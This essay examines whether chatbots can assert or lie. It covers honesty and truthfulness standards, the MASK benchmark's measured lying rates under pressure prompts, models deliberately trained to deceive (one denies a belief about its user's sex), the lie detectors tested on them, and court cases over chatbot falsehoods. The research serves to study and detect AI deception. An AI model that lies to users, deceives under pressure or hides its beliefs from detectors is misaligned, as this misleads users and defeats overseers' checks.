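Williams and Bayne's own proposal starts from small children, whose speech neither pretence nor proxies can explain. The father whose daughter answers "zoo!" isn't pretending that she spoke to him, and she isn't speaking for anyone else. But it is unclear whether she meets all the conditions for assertion. Williams and Bayne compare her with an infant who can take a few hesitant steps and is on the way to being a walker. They call her a *proto-asserter*, meaning that she has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only in part.

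They then go through the conditions that critics say chatbots fail, and argue that in most cases the evidence shows partial success.

| Condition | Toddlers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the words | partial, as with a child who says "dino!" at a picture but has a confused idea of dinosaurs | partial, and for many concepts perhaps better than a young child's |
| Beliefs and intentions | open to doubt | some states that work partly like beliefs, and others that guide tasks partly as intentions do |
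| Thinking about the hearer's mind | limited, and probably not in the way Grice's analysis requires | unreliable, but perhaps some sensitivity to what the hearer needs to know |
| Grasp of the norms | rudimentary | behaviour largely fits the norms, more so than a toddler's |
| Being open to sanction | can learn from correction, but don't guard a reputation | people track their credibility and can correct them, but losing it isn't bad for them |

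Williams and Bayne point out that blind people can partly understand what "red" means through its connections with other words. A system that has only read about colours might do so too. Concepts such as addition, permission and genes depend less on the senses.

Their evidence about models dates from 2023 and 2024. Smolin and Wilder's results make the entry on beliefs look somewhat stronger today. The entry on thinking about hearers has improved less clearly, because Zheng and colleagues found inconsistencies.

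Adding up partial successes makes sense only if no single condition is strictly necessary. Tiehen denies that language models perform any speech acts, because he thinks speech acts require a theory of mind and language models lack one. If he is right about the requirement, a model without a theory of mind can't compensate by doing well on the other conditions. Williams and Bayne in effect treat assertion as something a speaker can do imperfectly, without fully meeting every condition. Their best evidence is the toddler, who seems to tell her father something without the intentions that Tiehen's argument requires.

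Green and Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. They object that Nickel's description of machines as speech actants to "a substantial degree" leaves open whether the machines perform speech acts. They write that promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". If you bet a friend ten euros, for example, you either owe the money when the race is over or you don't.

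But their point concerns acts, whereas Williams and Bayne are mainly discussing the *capacity* to perform them. A child who is learning chess has part of the capacity to play, even if each of her moves is either legal or illegal. The two claims are compatible as long as a partial capacity sometimes produces a complete act. Williams and Bayne don't say that it does. They hold that proto-assertion is distinct from assertion proper, as toddling is from walking, so they still need an answer to Green and Michel about what the daughter did when she said "zoo!". It may be indeterminate whether she asserted anything. Ordinary concepts often have borderline cases. Even betting has them, for example when somebody mutters that he might put a tenner on the grey horse and his friend says "done".

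It is also unclear what calling a chatbot a proto-asserter adds. The definition requires only *some* of the features of assertion, or weak versions of them, and sets no minimum. Even Butlin and Viebahn's self-correcting thermometer has some of them. Williams and Bayne say that the thermometer deserves the name far less than a young child does, because it lacks so many of the others. This is reasonable, but they reach that verdict from the list of features, without using the concept of a proto-asserter. A dog that barks at a burglar also has some of the features, since it has interests and perhaps intentions. It would share the name with a chatbot, even though only the chatbot has words and the chatbot may have no interests, so we could predict very little about either from the name.

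The term is useful in one way, because it stops us from inferring that a machine has nothing in common with asserters when it fails one test. Williams and Bayne suggest that their main contribution is the idea that the capacity for assertion comes in degrees, and that the verdict on current chatbots matters less because it could change with the evidence.

Other intermediate labels raise the same difficulty. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* considers the proxy, pretence and partial views but prefers to call chatbot output a simulation of assertion, for which it proposes the term "degenerate speech acts". Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates, since simulating addition gives a real sum but simulating a storm produces no rain. To tell whether assertion is more like addition or a storm, we have to go back to the conditions for assertion and ask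 which of them matter.

For toddlers, "proto" also suggests development toward full assertion. The father answers "zoo!" with "What did you see there?", as if his daughter had already told him something, and many such exchanges probably help her learn to tell people things. A user who answers a chatbot this way changes the rest of the conversation, but usually not the model, unless the developer later trains it on what he wrote. If chatbots become full asserters, it will be mostly because their developers have built them differently, and the way they now talk to users does not guarantee that this will happen.

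## What depends on the answer for honesty, lying and liability

People already write honesty rules for chatbots, measure how often chatbots lie, and sue over what chatbots output, although philosophers don't agree on whether machines can assert anything. Some of these practices depend on assertion, but others need only statements. They may all seem to presuppose assertion because, on a common view, a liar is someone who asserts what she believes to be false.

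### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed standards that avoid the question of what goes on inside a machine. They distinguish two properties that people often run together. For every proposition *S*:

- a *truthful* system satisfies: states(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*)
- an *honest* system satisfies: states(*S*) ⇒ believes(*S*)

A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. An *undeluded* system believes only what is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful.

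Suppose a chatbot answers a tourist's question with "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." The answer is untruthful whatever the chatbot believes. It is honest but mistaken if the chatbot believes it, and dishonest if the chatbot believes the capital is Madrid. A true answer can also be dishonest, as when a chatbot that believes the capital is Barcelona outputs "Madrid" to please a user who has already given that answer.

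The honesty formula gives an odd result for anything that has no beliefs. A thermostat that displays "21°C" states something it doesn't believe, so by the formula it is dishonest, though nobody would call it that. The formula makes sense only for systems that have beliefs, and in 2021 Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the language models of the day had any. This is one reason they preferred to set standards for truthfulness.

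They also worried that a developer who wanted a system to deceive people could evade an honesty standard by building one whose beliefs nobody could read. Training might also produce what Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". If a system is rewarded both for passing honesty checks and for telling customers that a product is safe, it can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that the product is safe. A large system may also have no single part whose beliefs matter. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that her colleagues know is false. We might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't.

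Since nobody can build a system that is never wrong, "Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. To judge negligence, an assessor would consider what information the system had and what current AI can work out, but not why the system made the statement. "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" would be negligent today. A wrong founding date for an obscure village might not be, though it could become negligent as systems improve.

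Under this standard, somebody has to decide what is probably false, and Evans and colleagues fear that political interests could gain control of whoever decides. An honesty standard would be safer in this respect, because it compares a system's statements only with that system's beliefs.

A truthfulness standard also can't apply to every false sentence, since a teacher may have asked for some to use in a quiz. Whoever enforces the standard must therefore judge whether an output was presented as true. They can usually tell from the user's request and the rest of the conversation, without knowing whether the machine meant anything by the output. So the standard requires a rough distinction between sentences presented as true and other sentences, but it can apply even if the machine can't assert anything.

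### Defining a lie by what shaped it

Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation for truth. The definition does not mention intention or belief, and they suggest making it precise by asking what the system would have stated in different circumstances.

A chatbot that sells bus tours might tell a tourist that the Prado is closed when it is open. On this definition, the statement is a lie if the chatbot would have output it whenever doing so was likely to sell a tour, whether or not the museum was open. If the chatbot's output normally follows the museum's timetable, and the timetable was out of date, it has only made a mistake.

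The definition also covers some people who aren't liars in the ordinary sense. A man with a self-serving bias may sincerely claim credit for his team's successes and blame others for its failures, whatever the facts. Evans and colleagues accept this because they expect machines to show this pattern much more strongly, and because the harm to the hearer doesn't depend on what the machine believes.

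A more serious difficulty is the phrase "the speaker's benefit". If Butlin and Viebahn are right that current chatbots have no interests, nothing benefits the chatbot that sells tours, so it can't lie even on this definition. The bus company benefits instead. The obvious repair is to count benefits to whoever chose what the system is optimised for. The definition would then require only a statement and a history of selection, so a system that asserts nothing could still lie. It would then be natural to blame the company for the lies.

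### Indifference to truth

Other philosophers think "lie" is the wrong word, and call the output of chatbots *bullshit* in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. A student who bluffs about a book he hasn't read may say some true things, but only by luck.

On one version of this view, "hard" bullshit requires a speaker who wants to mislead the audience about his aims, while "soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth. Soft bullshit fits machines well, because a system with no attitudes has no concern for truth. Defenders of the view also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a chatbot is trying to perceive the world and getting it wrong.

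Indifference to truth alone, however, doesn't justify a criticism. A pack of cards printed with random sentences about geography is indifferent to truth, but it would be strange to accuse it of bullshitting. A chatbot's false answer is objectionable because it looks like a serious reply to a question. *The Polite Liar* includes this feature in its definition, which counts a communicative act as bullshit when its "assertoric force" depends on the impression it makes on the audience and not on evidence. A machine can meet that definition only if its output has assertoric force, so this charge requires more than the charge of soft bullshit does.

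*The Polite Liar* blames chatbots' confident guesses on the way developers train them. Human raters tend to prefer a full and polished answer to "I don't know", so training rewards guessing. In one example, a user asks the time in Tokyo and a chatbot replies that it is 3:47 PM. When the user objects, the chatbot apologises and admits that it has no access to the time.

A model with well-calibrated confidence can still mislead users. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it states all 50 answers flatly, a user who relies on them will be wrong 15 times without any warning. The fault is in presenting guesses in the form people use for assertions.

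Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth is partly an empirical question. *The Polite Liar* overstates the case when it claims that truth has no influence on what training rewards, because raters can check simple facts. Indifference is more plausible where neither the model nor the rater can check the answer, as with the time in Tokyo. The same chatbot could therefore be a bullshitter about one subject but not another.

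### Whether ordinary people think a robot can lie

In the textbook case of lying, a speaker says something false, believes it is false, and intends to deceive her hearer. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply this concept to machines. In his story, a guest asks Ken, a hotel receptionist, if he can speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies that she is not in the hotel.

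Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Mary was in her office in half of the stories, and in the other half she had just gone out without Ken knowing, so what he intended as a falsehood happened to be true. The final sample of 333 people gave these answers when asked whether Ken lied.

| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
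|---|---|---|
| What he said was false | 92% | 92% |
| What he said was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Roughly three quarters or more of each group thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when his reply was accidentally true, people were more willing to say this of the human than of the robot. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, although Kneer had expected that some people might accept that a robot can lie and still not blame it, as they might not blame a faulty lift.

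These results are weaker evidence about chatbots than they may appear. In the story, the robot *knows* Mary's habits and *thinks* she is in her office. Participants who accept the story have already granted that a machine can know and think, which is most of what philosophers disagree about. The experiment shows that people who imagine a machine with beliefs and plans of its own will call it a liar, but not that they would say the same of a chatbot that outputs "Barcelona".

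Participants also had to answer yes or no, so some may have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a fuel gauge is lying. In related research that Kneer mentions, people could ascribe either literal knowledge or "knowledge" in scare quotes to an artificial agent, and most chose the literal sense. That makes it less likely that participants were speaking loosely about lying, but doesn't rule it out.

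The third feature of lying, an intention to deceive, is disputed even for people. Kneer describes a case in which Sally, who is married, leaves an office party with her lover and says she is only dropping her lover off on the way home. Everyone knows about the affair, and Sally knows that they know, so she seems to have no intention of deceiving anyone. Many people still call this a lie. If they are right, something other than an intention to deceive must distinguish Sally from an actress who speaks the same line in a play. The natural explanation is that Sally asserts the line and the actress doesn't. On this view, a machine would have to assert something in order to lie, but it might not need to intend to deceive anyone.

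### Which outputs the developers' rules cover

Developers who write rules for chatbots also have to distinguish a lie from a line in a play. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. It holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than many people hold themselves to, and rules out even white lies. But it applies these norms only to "sincere assertions". Claude doesn't count as lying when it brainstorms, argues one side of a debate, writes a persuasive essay or plays a role that the user has set up. Claude may also explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it.

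OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, handles role-play differently. The February 2025 version makes the rule against lying a default that users can override with explicit instructions, for example by asking the chatbot to play a human. A business that builds a product on the model can't override it, because the rule protects users from being misled by the business.

For most purposes the two approaches have the same effect. If a user asks for a story in which a traveller arrives in "Barcelona, the capital of Spain", either chatbot may write it, but for different reasons. On Anthropic's account, the sentence can't be a lie because it isn't a sincere assertion. On OpenAI's account, the sentence is allowed because someone with the authority to suspend the rule has done so. Anthropic's account is closer to how we think about people. A novelist doesn't need her readers'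 permission to write falsehoods, because she isn't telling them that her story is true.

Read literally, the phrase "sincere assertions" implies that Claude can assert things, but the rule could serve most of its purpose without that implication. To train a model on it, a developer has to separate outputs that present something as the chatbot's own answer from those that don't, and can usually tell which is which from the user's request. A sceptic could accept all the same classifications and read "sincere assertion" as "what a reasonable user would take for one". The sceptic could also accept that Claude produces statements people can safely rely on when it follows the rule, but not that it is *being honest*.

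### Testing whether models lie

An honesty rule is easier to enforce if testers can measure whether models follow it. They must separate lies from mistakes, so they need a way to find out what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this by asking each model about the same proposition under different conditions.

They first ask the model neutrally, with nothing at stake, and repeat the question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief, *B*. If not, they record that the model has no belief. They also give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a public statement for a company with something to hide. Another language model identifies the proposition, *S*, that the reply commits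 to, if any. If *T* is the truth, the model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T* and lies when *S* ≠ *B*.

On this test, OpenAI's GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, xAI's Grok 2 in 63%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). An ordinary test of factual knowledge would have made the larger models look more trustworthy.

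Later models don't all follow this trend. The honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is the percentage of 500 private examples in which a model doesn't lie. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 when it reasoned before answering, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 44.5. Reasoning first seems to have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 72.3 to 82.1, but OpenAI's o3-mini did no better with more reasoning than with less. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4% in 2026, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

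Other developers have reported much worse results. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, although xAI's own limit was 50%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a test of seven newer models. Most still fitted the old pattern, but two were far more honest than it predicted. Whether a capable model lies on this benchmark therefore seems to depend largely on how its developer trained it.

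Scale Labs' benchmark counts a model as not lying if it evades the question or has no consistent belief, and such cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A system with no stable beliefs would get a perfect score on every example that tests for a belief. By the formula in *Truthful AI*, the same system would be dishonest whenever it stated anything. The benchmark's approach is more sensible, since a system without beliefs can't lie, but its score rewards having no beliefs as much as reporting them faithfully.

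Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that also requires the speaker to intend the hearer to accept the false statement. They don't test for this intention, but try to build it into the examples by choosing realistic situations and leaving out obvious fiction and requests such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese".

This works better for some examples than for others. When a sales chatbot tells a customer that a product doesn't have a known fault, but believes that it does, it misleads the customer. But in about a third of the private set, the model either continues a draft that already contains falsehoods or writes disinformation on request. A user who asks for a false press release knows that it is false. If the release deceives anyone, it will be the public, and the user will be the one presenting it as true, so the model's role resembles a ghostwriter's. Helping with disinformation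 is wrong, but it isn't clearly lying, and some of these texts might not count as sincere assertions under the exemption for persuasive writing in Anthropic's constitution.

MASK depends on models having belief-like states and producing statements that conflict with them. Calling such a conflict a lie also requires showing that the model asserted the statement, which MASK assumes.

### When the belief is in doubt

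Even the belief can be hard to establish. Suppose a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But it may have come to believe what it was taught, or it may have learned to produce those words as a reflex, with no view about the sky. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviews seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and finds little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

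They therefore trained 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning revealed a belief that they denied in their answers. One model believed that its user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it chose the feminine form *allée* for "went", citing the user's sex in its reasoning. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it said it had no information about that.

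This is among the best cases of a lying machine so far. The model's belief guides its behaviour on a different task, and its answer to a direct question contradicts that belief. But the developers trained the model to deny what it believed, so a sceptic could say that it is carrying out their deception. Even then, the model might also be lying on its own account, as a spy does when he tells a cover story his employers helped create.

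Cooney and colleagues used these models to test four lie detectors. Two read a model's internal activations, one examined the probabilities of its answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read its written reasoning. All four did fairly well on models that had only been told to lie, and better on more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, the first three fell to between 50% and 65% accuracy, where 50% is chance. The detector that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

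They note a circularity in this kind of research. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of known lies, but to know that something is a lie, they must already be able to detect the belief behind it. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The detectors might still be useful as one warning sign among several. But a regulator who made honesty a legal requirement would currently have no reliable way to enforce it, much as Evans and colleagues feared.

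### Requiring machines to show their grounds

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes another approach, which does not depend on belief or trust. Under this approach, in matters such as law, health and politics, a machine should state or deny something outright only if it can produce a *certificate*, a record of the grounds for the particular claim in a form that an auditor can check and citizens can challenge. Otherwise, it must return "Undetermined".

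The proposal borrows from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it. On his view, we may not say that the digit 7 either does or doesn't occur infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π until someone has proved one or the other. Jülich applies this rule only to what a machine may state, and does not change ordinary logic or truth.

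In Jülich's main example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. The chatbot applies a published standard, which requires that the secretary held office, granted the leases on favourable terms, and received a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange. At first the records show only that the benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, so it may have been below the threshold, and nothing in them links it to the leases. The chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Later a congressional committee finds that the payments did buy the favourable terms, and new records narrow the value to between $760,000 and $840,000. Every part of the standard now has support, so the chatbot may state that the secretary was corrupt.

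Denial requires grounds too, so a lack of evidence that he took a bribe doesn't entitle the machine to state that he didn't. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can also dispute the standard, for example by asking why the threshold is $500,000. The institution that chose the figure then has to defend it.

Jülich says the proposal doesn't depend on whether language models can assert. A person who makes a public accusation can be made to answer for it afterwards, but there may be nobody to answer for a machine's accusation, so the certificate gives the grounds in advance. This partly meets Schlangen's worry that someone who repeats a chatbot's output has nobody to refer doubters to, since that person can refer them to the certificate.

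It still requires someone to assert something. The decisive ground in the example is the committee's finding, which the committee asserted. A certificate for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could cite Article 5 of the Spanish constitution, which people drafted and voted for. The machine's entitlement comes from what identifiable people have vouched for, so such a system moves responsibility back to them.

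The proposal would be hard to apply to ordinary chatbots, because it assumes that each claim in their free-flowing text has already been identified and matched to a standard. Many readers may also never look at the certificate. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which providing sources didn't make people significantly more likely to check an answer. If so, certificates would protect the public mainly through the journalists, auditors and opponents who do look at them.

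### How courts have assigned chatbots' words

Courts have to decide who bears a loss even if it is unsettled whether an AI system can assert anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

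The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that he had reasonably relied on it. None of this requires the chatbot to have asserted anything. The tribunal saw no difference between the chatbot and an ordinary page of the airline's website, which nobody considers a speaker. The outcome would have been the same whether the chatbot's answer is described as Air Canada's assertion by proxy or only as an inaccurate statement for which the airline was responsible.

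In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have understood the output as stating actual facts. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users generally that the system made mistakes, and he soon established that the accusation was false.

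This is close to a ruling about force. The sentence about Walters had a clear content and was false, but in the circumstances it didn't count as a factual claim about him. The court considered how the reader would understand the words and didn't ask whether ChatGPT had meant them. The reasoning shouldn't stretch so far that a general warning alone keeps every answer from counting as a statement of fact. Companies could then invite people to rely on their chatbots and disclaim the answers.

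The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Under United States defamation law, fault means either carelessness or knowledge that the statement was false or probably false, depending on the case. The court looked for fault in the company, so a finding that ChatGPT itself "knew" the truth about Walters would have made no obvious difference.

Courts have been stricter when a company publishes a chatbot's words. In September 2025, a regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok claimed on the social network X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the false claim as xAI's own. Grok had posted it from a public account, so the company was in much the same position as a newspaper.

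People can also sue over a chatbot without treating its output as anyone's statement. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a role-playing chatbot after her teenage son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defectively designed product. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. If a chatbot is a dangerous product, its makers may be liable for fictional dialogue that states no facts.

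The law is hardest to apply where it requires intent to deceive, as it usually does for fraud. A company may profit from a chatbot's false statement that no employee intended or even knew about. Evans and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that rules about indirect responsibility would have to cover such cases. They also pointed out that companies lie less than they otherwise might because employees who lie can be personally liable. This gives a salesman a reason to refuse if his manager tells him to deceive customers, and replacing him with a chatbot removes that deterrent.
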